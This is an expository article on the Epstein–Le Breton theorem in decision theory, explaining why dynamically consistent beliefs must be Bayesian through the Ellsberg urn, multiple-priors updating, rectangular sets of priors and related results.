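# The Epstein–Le Breton theorem: dynamic consistency and Bayesian beliefs

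## Why does ambiguity aversion conflict with keeping to a plan?

The Epstein–Le Breton theorem is a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, proved that if an agent satisfies axioms close to the standard ones and keeps to its plans when new information arrives, then its beliefs form a single probability measure, which it updates by Bayes' rule. The result bears on a long dispute about ambiguity aversion, the preference for betting on events of known probability over events of unknown probability. Many people have this preference, and economists describe it with models in which an agent's beliefs need not form a single probability measure. The theorem implies that such an agent, if it meets the other axioms, will sometimes make a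 plan and then want to drop it after hearing news that the plan had allowed for. The theorem is also part of the case for Bayesian updating. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency, which means keeping to such plans, "the primary justification for Bayesian updating".

### Acts, events and the sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the framework in 1954. A *state* is a full description of one way the uncertain matter might turn out. Exactly one state is true, and the agent does not know which. An *event* is a set of states. An *act* is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each state. The agent ranks acts, and the theorist has to infer everything else, including the agent's beliefs, from that ranking.

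Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, illustrate the conflict with an urn adapted from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or green in a proportion the agent doesn't know. Someone draws one ball. There are three states, one for each colour, and an act is a list of three payoffs in the order red, blue, green. A bet on red that pays 1 if it wins and nothing otherwise is (1, 0, 0), and a bet on "blue or green" is (0, 1, 1). The payoffs are in units of utility, so attitudes to risk don't affect the example.

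Under Savage's second postulate, P2, now usually called the *sure-thing principle*, the ranking of two acts that agree outside an event does not depend on what they give outside it. Formally, if fEh is the act that gives what f gives on the event E and what h gives elsewhere, then for all acts f, g, h and h′, the agent weakly prefers fEh to gEh exactly when it weakly prefers fEh′ to gEh′. Savage motivated the principle with a businessman who is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that, for an agent with a complete and transitive ranking, P2 is equivalent to a similar rule of case-by-case reasoning. The agent divides the states into cases, and if replacing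 g by f in any one case, with the rest held fixed, never makes things worse, then f is at least as good as g overall.

In the urn, "red" and "blue" both pay 0 if the ball is green, while "red or green" and "blue or green" both pay 1. The two pairs of bets are otherwise identical. An agent that obeys P2 and prefers "red" to "blue" must therefore also prefer "red or green" to "blue or green".

Savage derived *subjective expected utility* from P2 and his other postulates. In this theory, the agent has a single probability measure p over the states and a utility function u, and values an act f at the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(f(s)). The measure is the agent's own and need not match any objective frequency. The standard assumption is that when the agent learns that an event E has occurred, it applies *Bayes' rule*, which sets the new probability of any event A to p(A and E) divided by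 p(E).

### The Ellsberg pattern

People in this experiment typically report choices that violate P2. They prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer betting on "blue or green" to betting on "red or green". No single probability measure fits both choices. The first requires p(red) > p(blue), while the second requires p(blue) + p(green) > p(red) + p(green), which simplifies to p(blue) > p(red).

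The reason for these choices is nevertheless obvious. In each pair, people take the bet whose odds they know. The chance of red is exactly 1/3 and that of "blue or green" is exactly 2/3, but the chances of the other two bets depend on a mixture they know nothing about.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed that reason into the *multiple-priors model*, also known as maxmin expected utility. An agent with too little information to settle on one prior (a probability measure held before any news) uses a set of them and values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Under the usual independence axiom, mixing two acts with any third act leaves their ranking unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state, because an act whose outcome varies might hedge one of the two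 and not the other. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, read the set of priors as a panel of experts. The agent then judges each act by the expert most pessimistic about it, who may differ from act to act.

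For the urn, Epstein and Schneider give the agent every prior in which red has probability 1/3, blue has some probability b between 1/6 and 1/2, and green has the remaining 2/3 − b. In terms of balls, the agent takes seriously anything from 15 to 45 blue ones. The four bets then have these values:

- "Red" wins with probability 1/3 under every prior, so it is worth 1/3.
- "Blue" wins with probability b, which is lowest at 1/6, so it is worth 1/6.
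- "Red or green" wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b. This is lowest when b is 1/2, so the bet is worth 1/2.
- "Blue or green" wins with probability b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 under every prior, so it is worth 2/3.

Red beats blue, and "blue or green" beats "red or green", as in the reported choices.

### What happens when news arrives

So far the agent chooses once and learns nothing before the payoff. Now suppose it learns whether the ball is green before the payoff. It holds a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is green, and if the ball is not green, it must bet on red or blue. Planning to bet on red is equivalent to choosing the act "red or green", and planning to bet on blue is equivalent to choosing "blue or green". The agent prefers the plan to bet on blue because, by the values above, it is worth 2/3 and the plan to bet on red is worth 1/2.

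Whether the agent will carry out its plan depends on its *conditional preference*, its ranking of acts after learning that an event has occurred. *Dynamic consistency* means that its ranking of plans before information arrives agrees with its ranking afterward. In the version that Bastianello and colleagues use, the agent prefers act f to act g after learning event E exactly when, before any news, it would have preferred to replace g with f on E and keep g elsewhere. *Consequentialism*, which here is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name, means that the agent ignores what would have happened had an event not occurred when choosing after that event. Two acts with the same outcomes throughout E are therefore equally good once the agent knows E. Galanis (2021) points out in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs* that the two conditions together underlie backward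 induction, the method of solving a decision problem from its last choice to its first.

Theorists have never agreed on a rule for learning in the multiple-priors model. The most direct is *prior-by-prior updating*, which applies Bayes' rule to every measure in the set and then values acts by their lowest expected utility over the updated set. If the agent hears "not green", a prior that gave blue probability b now gives red probability (1/3) / (1/3 + b) and blue probability b / (1/3 + b). The table shows the results for three of the priors, and its last row gives the lowest value over the whole set.

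| Prior probability of blue | "Red or green", before news | "Blue or green", before news | "Red or green", after "not green" | "Blue or green", after "not green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (15 balls) | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 (30 balls) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 (45 balls) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| **Lowest over the set** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **2/5** | **1/3** |

Before the news, the agent plans to bet on blue. When it hears "not green", it bets on red instead, because "red or green" is now worth 2/5 and "blue or green" only 1/3. If it had heard "green", both acts would have paid 1 and it would have been indifferent. The agent violates dynamic consistency because it ranked the plan to bet on red lower at the start, even though that plan is better after "not green" and no worse after "green".

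The agent drops its plan because the news removes the exact odds that made the plan attractive. Before the news, "blue or green" was certain to cover 60 balls, since fewer blue balls would mean more green ones. Once the agent knows that the ball is not green, the act is simply a bet on blue, and nothing offsets the possibility that blue balls are scarce. If there are only 15 of them, blue wins in 15 cases out of 45. A bet on red is now ambiguous too, since its odds depend on the unknown number of blue balls, but its worst case is better, at 30 out of 75.

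The same conflict arises outside examples with coloured balls. Bastianello and colleagues give a climate policy example with the same structure, using three scenarios for how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide. Their experts know that the low scenario has probability 1/3, but have no information on how the remaining probability divides between medium and high. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, find a related problem in statistics, where researchers often choose a procedure for its worst-case performance before seeing any data. In one of their examples, a drug regulator publishes an approval rule, receives trial data that fully satisfy it, and rejects the drug anyway.

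### Why one probability measure rules the reversal out

Each of the first three rows of the table uses a single prior, and the ranking is the same before and after the news. With 15 blue balls, "red or green" ranks higher; with 45, it ranks lower; with 30, the acts tie. The ranking reverses only in the last row, whose entries come from different priors.

This holds for any single measure p that gives "not green" a positive probability. Before the news, the value of "red or green" minus that of "blue or green" is p(red) − p(blue). After "not green", Bayes' rule divides the probabilities of red and blue by the same positive number, p(red) + p(blue), and the difference becomes

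(p(red) − p(blue)) / (p(red) + p(blue)).

Dividing by a positive number does not change the sign, so whichever bet was ahead stays ahead. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, makes the same comparison in an urn of the same size, and adds that the payoff on green does not affect such an agent's choice between the other two colours, which is the independence P2 requires.

The general reason is the *law of iterated expectations*. For any act f and any event E to which p gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1,

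value of f = p(E) × (value of f given E) + p(not E) × (value of f given not E).

The value of an act today is the average of its values after each possible message, weighted by the probability of the message. If act f is at least as good as act g after every message, its average is at least as high. If f and g give the same outcomes outside the event E, the part of the average that comes from outside E is the same for both, so the agent ranks them today as it would given E. Epstein and Schneider state that when an agent's preferences satisfy expected utility theory at every stage, they are dynamically consistent if and only if the agent updates its prior by Bayes' rule. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) formally proved the connection in a fully subjective setting, where even the probabilities must be derived from the agent's preferences.

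Taking the minimum over a set of priors breaks this averaging. After "not green", the lowest value of "blue or green" is 1/3, and the lowest probability of green in the set is 1/6. An agent that worked backwards from these two figures would value the act at 5/6 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 1 = 4/9, below the 2/3 it originally assigns. No prior in the set produces 4/9, because the 1/3 requires 15 blue balls and the 1/6 requires 45. (A set that already contained all such combinations, called a rectangular set, would have no such gap.) For "red or green", both worst cases occur at 45 blue balls, and working backwards gives 5/6 × 2/5 + 1/6 × 1 = 1/2, its original value. The agent's first ranking therefore depends on the uncertainty about blue and green cancelling out, which no longer happens once green is ruled out.

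### Is the updating rule to blame?

Replacing prior-by-prior updating with another rule can move the reversal to a different problem without eliminating it. One alternative keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability. In the urn, the prior with 45 blue balls makes "not green" most likely, so after that message the agent would give blue a probability of 3/5 and bet on it, as planned. Without the ticket, however, green pays nothing, and the agent originally plans to bet on red, because red has probability 1/3 while blue's could be as low as 1/6. When it hears "not green", it switches to blue.

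Hanany and Klibanoff explain why, using an urn with slightly different numbers. Once the agent knows that the ball is not green, the problems with and without the ticket offer the same bets with the same payoffs. If consequentialism holds, the agent must choose the same colour in both. In the Ellsberg pattern, the agent plans to choose blue in one and red in the other, so they must abandon at least one of the plans, whatever rule they use to update.

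That argument covers one urn, one piece of news and one pattern of choices. It leaves open whether some other model without a single probability measure would let an agent keep its plans whatever it might learn.

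## What exactly does the theorem assume and prove?

Epstein and Le Breton proved that no such model exists if the agent satisfies the rest of Savage's axioms both before and after the news. According to Wang's (2003) summary in *Conditional preferences and updating*, a dynamically consistent agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle must update by Bayes' rule. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, describe the conclusion as *probabilistic sophistication*, which means that the agent has a single probability measure over the states and ranks acts only by the distributions over outcomes that they induce under that measure. The agent doesn't have to rank those distributions by expected utility, so the conclusion is weaker than Savage's.

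### The axioms

The theorem drops P2 and keeps the others. For acts with finitely many possible outcomes, they are:

- P1: The agent's ranking of acts is complete, meaning that it can compare any two, and transitive.
- P3: Unless the agent treats the event E as impossible, it prefers xEh to yEh exactly when it prefers the outcome x to the outcome y.
- P4: The agent's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prizes. If it would rather win a good prize on A than on B, with the same consolation prize otherwise, the same is true for any other pair of a better and a worse prize.
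- P5: The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- P6: If the agent strictly prefers f to g, there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act to any given outcome on one of them does not overturn the preference.

P4 lets a theorist infer beliefs from choices. If the agent would rather bet on A than on B, it judges A more likely. P6 requires infinitely many states. The urn has three, but adding a spinner that can stop at any angle would supply the rest. P3 is related to P2, the postulate the theorem drops. P3 makes the ranking of two *outcomes* on E independent of what happens outside E, and P2 extends this to any two *acts*. Baccelli and Hartmann show that P3, like P2, is equivalent to a dominance condition.

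The remaining assumptions concern the agent's preferences after it receives news. Suppose the agent's plan gives h if E does not occur, and the agent then learns that E has occurred. If it is dynamically consistent, it now prefers f to g exactly when it earlier preferred fEh to gEh. Stomper and Vierø (2015), in *Iterated Expectations under Rank-Dependent Expected Utility and Model Consistency*, use this comparison to define conditional preference. They call h the benchmark and interpret it as what the agent believes it would have received if E had not occurred. The agent's ranking after E may depend on h, so the definition does not assume consequentialism.

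Dynamic consistency alone does not restrict the initial ranking, because any agent could keep its plans by consulting its old ranking after every piece of news. The restriction comes from *model consistency*, Epstein and Le Breton's term for the requirement that updated preferences obey the same axioms as the initial ones. This requirement is natural because any "initial" preference is itself the product of earlier news.

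The theorem assumes that the agent's initial ranking satisfies P1 and P3 to P6, and that its preference given E and h does too, for every act h and every event E that the agent does not treat as impossible. It proves that there is exactly one probability measure p such that the agent ranks acts by the distributions they induce under p. After learning E, the agent judges the likelihood of an event A by p(A and E) / p(E).

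### A reconstruction of the proof

The proof below is a reconstruction and may differ from Epstein and Le Breton's own. It relies on a theorem that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler published in 1992.

**Step 1.** For each event E and benchmark h, define the agent's preference given E and h by comparing fEh with gEh, as above.

**Step 2.** For two disjoint events A and B inside E, one act gives a better outcome on A and a worse one on B, and another act swaps these two outcomes. The agent judges A more likely than B if it prefers the act that gives the better outcome on A. This judgement must not depend on the stakes (the two outcomes) or on the benchmark.

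The theorem assumes independence from the stakes through P4, which model consistency extends to preferences after news. Independence from the benchmark then follows if the agent strictly ranks at least three outcomes. Call them low, middle and high, and let C be an event disjoint from A and B. The table lists payoffs on A, B and C in that order, with everything else held constant.

| | Act that pays more on A | Act that pays more on B |
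|---|---|---|
| First comparison | (high, middle, middle) | (middle, high, middle) |
| Second comparison | (middle, low, middle) | (low, middle, middle) |
| Third comparison | (high, middle, high) | (middle, high, high) |

The first and second comparisons differ only in the stakes on A and B, since every act pays middle on C. By P4 given "A or B", the agent's ranking stays the same. In the second comparison, the left-hand act pays middle on A and C and low on B, so it is also a bet on "A or C". Likewise, the right-hand act is a bet on "B or C". Raising the stakes of these bets from middle and low to high and middle gives the third comparison, and by P4 given "A, B or C", the ranking again stays the same. The first and third comparisons differ only in the payoff on C, and raising it from middle to high doesn't affect whether the agent judges A or B likelier.

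A low payoff on C makes no difference either. The acts (middle, low, low) and (low, middle, low) are bets on A and on B within "A, B or C", and raising their stakes gives the first comparison. The argument works for any three outcomes the agent strictly ranks, and P3 covers outcomes the agent is indifferent between. A benchmark has finitely many outcomes, so changing it on one event at a time can turn it into any other benchmark.

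**Step 3.** Let A and B be any disjoint events, and let E be their union. Step 2 then gives the axiom that Machina and Schmeidler call *strong comparative probability*. Under this axiom, the agent's choice between having the better of two outcomes on A and having it on B depends neither on the two outcomes nor on what the acts yield outside E.

**Step 4.** Machina and Schmeidler proved that an agent that satisfies this axiom together with P1, P3, P5 and P6 is probabilistically sophisticated, with a unique measure p. The axiom implies that adding an event C, disjoint from both A and B, to each of them never changes which is likelier, as additive probabilities require. P6 then ensures that events can be divided finely enough to determine exact probabilities. If A and B are disjoint and equally probable, the agent is indifferent to swapping its payoffs on them. When two acts induce the same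 distribution over outcomes, a finite series of such swaps turns one into the other, so the agent is indifferent between them.

**Step 5.** By model consistency, the same theorem applies to the agent's preference given E and h, so that preference must also have a unique measure. Dividing p by p(E) preserves the likelihood order of events inside E and gives E probability 1. The agent's new probability for any event A must therefore be p(A and E) / p(E), which is Bayes' rule.

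### Where the urn agent breaks the axioms

The Ellsberg pattern conflicts with step 2 because raising the payoff on green from 0 to 1 changes the agent's preferred bet from red to blue.

The derivation in step 2 also shows that changing the stakes alone must cause a reversal somewhere. For the multiple-priors agent, hold the payoff on green at 1 and let the other payoffs vary:

- With stakes of 2 and 1, the bet on red is (2, 1, 1), worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. The bet on blue is (1, 2, 1), worth 1 + 1/6 = 7/6. The agent bets on red.
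- With stakes of 1 and 0, these are the familiar bets on "red or green" and "blue or green", worth 1/2 and 2/3. The agent bets on blue.

An agent could keep both of these plans after hearing "not green" by considering the payoff of 1 it would have received on green. But its updated preferences would then violate P4, because it would treat red as more likely than blue at one pair of stakes and less likely at the other. Giving up consequentialism is therefore not enough to satisfy Epstein and Le Breton's axioms.

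The agent may still assign ordinary probabilities to some events, such as 1/3 to red and 2/3 to "blue or green". In *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, Epstein and Zhang (2000) give axioms that make the agent probabilistically sophisticated over unambiguous acts only. They derive both the set of unambiguous acts and the probabilities from the agent's preferences.

### One probability measure without expected utility

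"Bayesian" often describes an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. In the title of the 1993 paper, it refers only to beliefs. Strzalecki notes that probabilistic sophistication covers many criteria other than expected utility, including ones that allow the choices in the Allais paradox. In these choices, which Maurice Allais described in 1953, many people prefer a certain prize to a gamble with a small risk of getting nothing, but prefer the gamble once the same chance of a prize is removed from both options.

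Suppose that an agent draws one of 100 equally likely tickets. The payoffs in the table are utilities.

| Act | Tickets 1–9 | Tickets 10–84 | Tickets 85–100 | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with 10 on the last tickets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky, with 10 on the last tickets | 0 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Safe, with 0 on the last tickets | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Risky, with 0 on the last tickets | 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |

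The agent values acts by *rank-dependent expected utility*, which John Quiggin proposed in 1982. The weight on each outcome is w(probability of that outcome or a worse one) − w(probability of a worse one), where w is an increasing function. In this example, w(q) = √q, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In the second row, the outcome 0 has probability 0.09 and gets weight √0.09 = 0.3. The outcome 10 gets √0.25 − √0.09 = 0.2, and 14 gets the remaining 0.5. The act is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 9.

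The agent chooses the safe act when the last 16 tickets pay 10 and the risky act when they pay 0, which violates P2. No assignment of utilities to the payoffs would make these choices consistent with expected utility. The last 16 tickets contribute equally to both acts in each pair, so the first choice requires 84 × u(10) to exceed 75 × u(14) + 9 × u(0), and the second requires the opposite.

This agent nevertheless has the beliefs of a single probability measure, which gives each ticket 1/100. If it hears that the ticket is between 1 and 84, it gives tickets 1–9 probability 9/84 and tickets 10–84 probability 75/84, whatever tickets 85–100 would have paid. It would rather bet on tickets 10–84 than on tickets 1–9, at any stakes and with any benchmark. The forgone payoff affects only how much risk it is willing to take. If it would have received 10, it still chooses the safe act, and if it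 would have received 0, it still chooses the risky one, so it carries out both plans. Unlike the urn agent, it satisfies P4 after the news, because it always prefers a higher probability of the better outcome.

Adding axioms can make model consistency a much stricter condition. Stomper and Vierø require a rank-dependent agent to remain rank-dependent after news. For acts that rank the states in the same order, they find that this holds in general only if the benchmark pays the best possible outcome on some event and the worst possible outcome everywhere else. If 0 is the worst possible outcome, a benchmark of 0 on the last tickets meets their condition, but a benchmark of 10 does not. Epstein and Le Breton's axioms allow both because they require one probability measure but no particular formula for valuing risks.

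Tallon and Vergnaud find the same division between the two paradoxes using a different method. They weaken dynamic consistency so that it no longer implies the full sure-thing principle. The weaker condition allows some models other than expected utility, but those models still cannot account for Ellsberg's choices.

### The folk theorem

Adding consequentialism gives a stronger conclusion with a much shorter proof. Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply P2, a result Lapied and Toquebeuf call the "folk theorem" of decision theory. Ghirardato made this connection part of an axiomatic foundation for subjective expected utility and Bayesian updating.

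Standard methods in applied economics rely on both conditions. Stomper and Vierø give the example of pricing a financial option by working backwards through a tree of possible asset prices. The analyst uses dynamic consistency to turn the holder's plan for exercising the option into a list of payoffs, and consequentialism to replace each branch of the tree with a single value.

The following proof is again a reconstruction. Take any event E and any acts f, g, h and h′, and suppose the agent weakly prefers fEh to gEh.

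1. These two acts agree outside E. By dynamic consistency, the agent still weakly prefers fEh to gEh after learning E.
2. On E itself, fEh gives the same outcomes as fEh′, and gEh gives the same as gEh′. By consequentialism, the agent is indifferent within each of these pairs once it knows E. It therefore weakly prefers fEh′ to gEh′ after learning E.
3. The acts fEh′ and gEh′ also agree outside E. By dynamic consistency, the agent weakly preferred fEh′ to gEh′ before the news.

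The same steps with h and h′ exchanged prove the converse, so P2 holds for the event E. If the agent could learn any event, P2 holds for every event, and together with Savage's remaining axioms it implies subjective expected utility. Dynamic consistency then requires Bayes' rule, as it does for any agent that maximises expected utility both before and after learning an event.

The proof treats a plan carried out in stages as equivalent to a single act with the same final payoffs. This assumes that the agent does not care when it receives information, which Lapied and Toquebeuf identify as one of Ghirardato's assumptions. They also cite two similar results for lotteries with known probabilities, where the corresponding assumption is that an agent judges a two-stage lottery only by its overall probabilities. Edi Karni and Schmeidler showed in 1991 that, under this assumption and consequentialism,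 dynamic consistency is equivalent to the independence axiom. Oscar Volij showed in 1994 that, under dynamic consistency and this assumption, consequentialism is equivalent to independence, and that, under dynamic consistency and consequentialism, the assumption is equivalent to independence.

Ghirardato's result has a stronger conclusion than Epstein and Le Breton's, since it rules out the Allais agent as well as the Ellsberg agent, but it also assumes more about forgone outcomes. An agent that satisfies Ghirardato's axioms maximises expected utility and therefore satisfies Epstein and Le Breton's axioms too, but the Allais agent satisfies only Epstein and Le Breton's. However, the short proof of P2 uses neither P4 nor P6, so it applies directly to an urn with three states. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, Ghirardato also replaces P3 with a more intuitive version.

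Later papers often cite the two results together. Hill (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, lists both as sources of the same criticism of models that depart from expected utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues cite both for the claim that ambiguity aversion forces a choice between consequentialism and dynamic consistency, and explain in a footnote how the two results differ. That claim fits Ghirardato's result better. An ambiguity-averse agent can avoid his conclusion and keep its plans by giving up consequentialism. But if its choices follow the Ellsberg pattern, its updated preferences will still violate one of Epstein and Le Breton's axioms.

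The phrase "folk theorem" has a second use in this literature. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) applies it to a result it credits to Truman Bewley and to Epstein and Le Breton. In Bewley's model, an agent with a set of priors prefers one act to another only if every prior favours it, and cannot compare the two when its priors disagree. The result is that, for such an agent, dynamic consistency is equivalent to prior-by-prior updating. The agent can keep many priors without contradicting the 1993 theorem because its ranking of acts is incomplete, which violates P1.

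## How can an ambiguity-averse agent escape the theorem?

The urn agent violates P4, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but under prior-by-prior updating it still plans to bet on blue and then bets on red. Theorists who want to keep ambiguity aversion therefore have to give up more than P4. Some require consistency only for news the agent expects, and others let its earlier plan influence how it updates. The remaining proposals accept that the agent will change its mind, leave some acts unranked, or redefine the purpose of a plan.

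### Consistency along one event tree

Epstein and Le Breton require consistency whatever event the agent learns, but an agent often knows what kind of news is coming. An *event tree* is a fixed list of what the agent can learn and when. In the urn problem, the agent first hears "green" or "not green" and then learns the final result. Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker observed in 1998 that a multiple-priors agent keeps its plans along such a tree if its set of priors has a particular structure, now called *rectangularity*.

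For a tree in which the agent learns whether E has occurred, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, write the condition as

C = {αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂ : α ∈ A, p₁ ∈ C₁, p₂ ∈ C₂}.

Here C is the set of priors, A is the range of probabilities they give to E, and C₁ and C₂ contain their Bayesian updates on E and on "not E". A rectangular set contains every combination of a probability from A, an update from C₁ and an update from C₂, even when these come from different priors. In a longer tree, the same must hold at every step. Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent with multiple-priors preferences at every point in the tree is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior.

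The original set for the urn is not rectangular. The probability of "not green" ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability of red given "not green" ranges from 2/5 to 2/3, but each value of one goes with only one value of the other. To fix this, Epstein and Schneider replace the set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This changes the values of the bets as follows.

| Bet | Original set | Smallest rectangular set |
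|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The agent now prefers "red or green" to "blue or green" both before and after hearing "not green", so it keeps its plan. But this reverses one of the two Ellsberg choices. The value of 4/9 comes from a measure corresponding to 50 red balls, 25 blue and 15 green, although the agent knows that only 30 are red.

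A smaller rectangular set would not solve the problem. The probability of red is the probability of "not green" times the probability of red given "not green". If this product must equal 1/3 for every combination of the two factors, neither factor can vary, so the set contains only one prior. An agent that expects to learn whether the ball is green must therefore give up either its exact odds for red or all of its ambiguity.

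Epstein and Schneider reply that the set of probability laws representing an agent's preferences can differ from the set it thinks possible, because the representing set also reflects how the agent reasons backwards through the tree. The agent therefore need not believe that there might be 50 red balls. But it still makes the choice that Ellsberg's subjects reject, and Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this example.

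Epstein and Schneider find a rectangular set of priors more natural in many economic applications than in Ellsberg's urn, where the agent knows that the blue and green balls total 60. Suppose a quantity rises or falls by one each period, and the agent knows only that the probability of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent allows any probability in that range at each step, whatever happened earlier, its set of priors is rectangular. The agent has no information linking the steps, so it has no reason to exclude any combination of these probabilities.

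Rectangularity also depends on the tree. The original set of priors is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is *red*, since every prior assigns probability 1/3 to red. In that case, the agent can make both Ellsberg choices and keep its plans.

In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) finds a similar problem in statistics. In one version of the example, an agent must decide whether to approve a policy. A study will reveal whether the policy's effect in another population was −2 or 2, which the agent considers equally likely. The effect in the target population may differ from the study's result by up to 1, but the agent is sure that it averages 0 over the two cases. Approving the policy whatever the study finds is therefore worth 0 under every prior. An agent that works backwards instead uses the worst case after each result, which is −3 after −2 and 1 after 2. It values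 approval at the average of these, −1, even though it is sure that the average effect is 0.

Lim studies problems in which all priors agree on the probabilities of the data. In these problems, working backwards adds no new beliefs about the quantity of interest exactly when the set of priors has a structure that Lim calls *partially identified ambiguity*. In the example, this condition requires that the agent can combine any belief it allows about the target effect in the −2 case with any it allows in the 2 case. The belief that the overall average is 0 violates the condition because it links the two cases. If the agent dropped that belief and allowed every distribution within each range, the condition would hold.

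The *smooth ambiguity model*, another common model of ambiguity aversion, permits consistency in fewer situations. The agent assigns weights to the priors themselves. It calculates an act's expected utility under each prior, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and takes the weighted average. If φ is concave, a bad result under one prior counts for more than an equally good result under another. For a tree with two possible messages, Savochkin and colleagues ask when such an agent can satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. With a smooth, strictly concave φ and some technical conditions, they find only three cases:

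- The agent has no ambiguity about which message it will receive.
- The agent has no ambiguity left after it receives the message.
- The function φ is exponential, so adding the same utility to every outcome never changes the agent's ranking. In addition, its ranking of acts within each event must not vary with the probability of that event.

None of these cases allows the Ellsberg choices when the agent will learn whether the ball is green, because its choice between betting on red and betting on blue would still depend on the payoff if the ball is green.

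Even along a fixed tree, a multiple-priors agent must keep updating the priors it started with to stay dynamically consistent. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan, 2026) considers an agent that instead rebuilds its set around its latest estimate. The agent first gives a hypothesis a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, then receives a signal that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Prior-by-prior updating gives a range of about 0.63 to 0.90, but the agent rebuilds its set as 0.7 to 0.9. It must choose between a sure payoff of 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 if the hypothesis is true and −1 if it is false. The bet's lowest expected value is 0.26 over the updated set and 0.4 over the rebuilt one. The agent therefore plans to take the sure payoff after this signal, but takes the bet when the signal arrives.

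Bayes' rule multiplies the odds under every prior by four, so the highest odds in the updated set are still about 5.4 times the lowest. In the rebuilt set, they are only 3.9 times the lowest. Yan proves a general limit on rules that build a set continuously from the current estimate. If evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can point in any direction, such a rule cannot both match prior-by-prior updating and shrink its sets to a single measure that leaves every hypothesis possible, unless its sets had only one member from the start.

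### Letting the plan affect the update

Hanany and Klibanoff allow the agent to learn any event to which all its priors give positive probability. They give up the assumption that its updated beliefs depend only on its old beliefs and the news. In their approach, the update also depends on the plan the agent chose and the options it had. The version of their rule that keeps the most priors works as follows when the agent has chosen plan g and learns E:

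1. Compare g with the available options that give the same outcomes as g outside E. A prior supports g if g has at least as high an expected utility under it as each of these options.
2. Update the supporting priors by Bayes' rule and find the lowest expected utility that g has under any of them.
3. Return to the original set, keep every prior whose update gives g at least that expected utility, and discard the rest. The updates of the remaining priors are the agent's new set.

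In the urn problem with the ticket on green, the agent plans to bet on blue. The priors with at least 30 blue balls support this plan, so the agent discards those with fewer. After "not green", the probability of red ranges from 2/5 to 1/2. The bet on blue is worth 1/2 and the bet on red 2/5, so the agent bets on blue. Without the ticket, it plans to bet on red and discards the priors with more than 30 blue balls. The probability of red now ranges from 1/2 to 2/3, and the agent bets on red. The agent thus makes both Ellsberg choices and carries out its plan in each case.

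Hanany and Klibanoff show, by adding a third option, that the agent cannot always update to the prior with exactly 30 blue balls, even though that prior survives in both problems. In this urn, the new option could pay 0.55 if the ball is red or blue, and the same as before if it is green. The agent's initial plans do not change. After "not green", the new option is worth 0.55 for certain, so to carry out its plan without the ticket, the agent must give red a probability of at least 0.55. With the ticket, it must give blue at least 0.55, and therefore red at most 0.45. No single belief about the colour of the ball supports both plans, although the news and the remaining options are the same.

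Hanany and Klibanoff also weaken dynamic consistency. They require the chosen plan to remain at least as good as the available options that agree with it outside E, but let the agent change its ranking of the options it rejected. They prove that no update rule that keeps the agent within the multiple-priors model can always preserve the whole ranking of those options, as Epstein and Le Breton's condition requires.

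*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2008) extends the approach to other models, including the smooth one. In an example equivalent to this urn, the agent considers only two compositions, with 20 or 40 blue balls, and initially gives them equal weight. After "not green", Bayes' rule would reduce the weight on 20 blue balls to 0.417. Red and blue would then have the same average chance of winning, but blue's chance could be as low as 2/5, while red's could be no lower than 3/7. With an exponential φ, the agent would slightly prefer red, so if it held the ticket it would abandon its plan to bet on blue. Under the paper's rule, for one such φ, the weight on 20 blue balls is 0.459 if the agent planned to bet on red, and 0.376 if it held the ticket and planned to bet on blue. Compared with Bayes' rule, this gives more weight to the composition that favours the plan.

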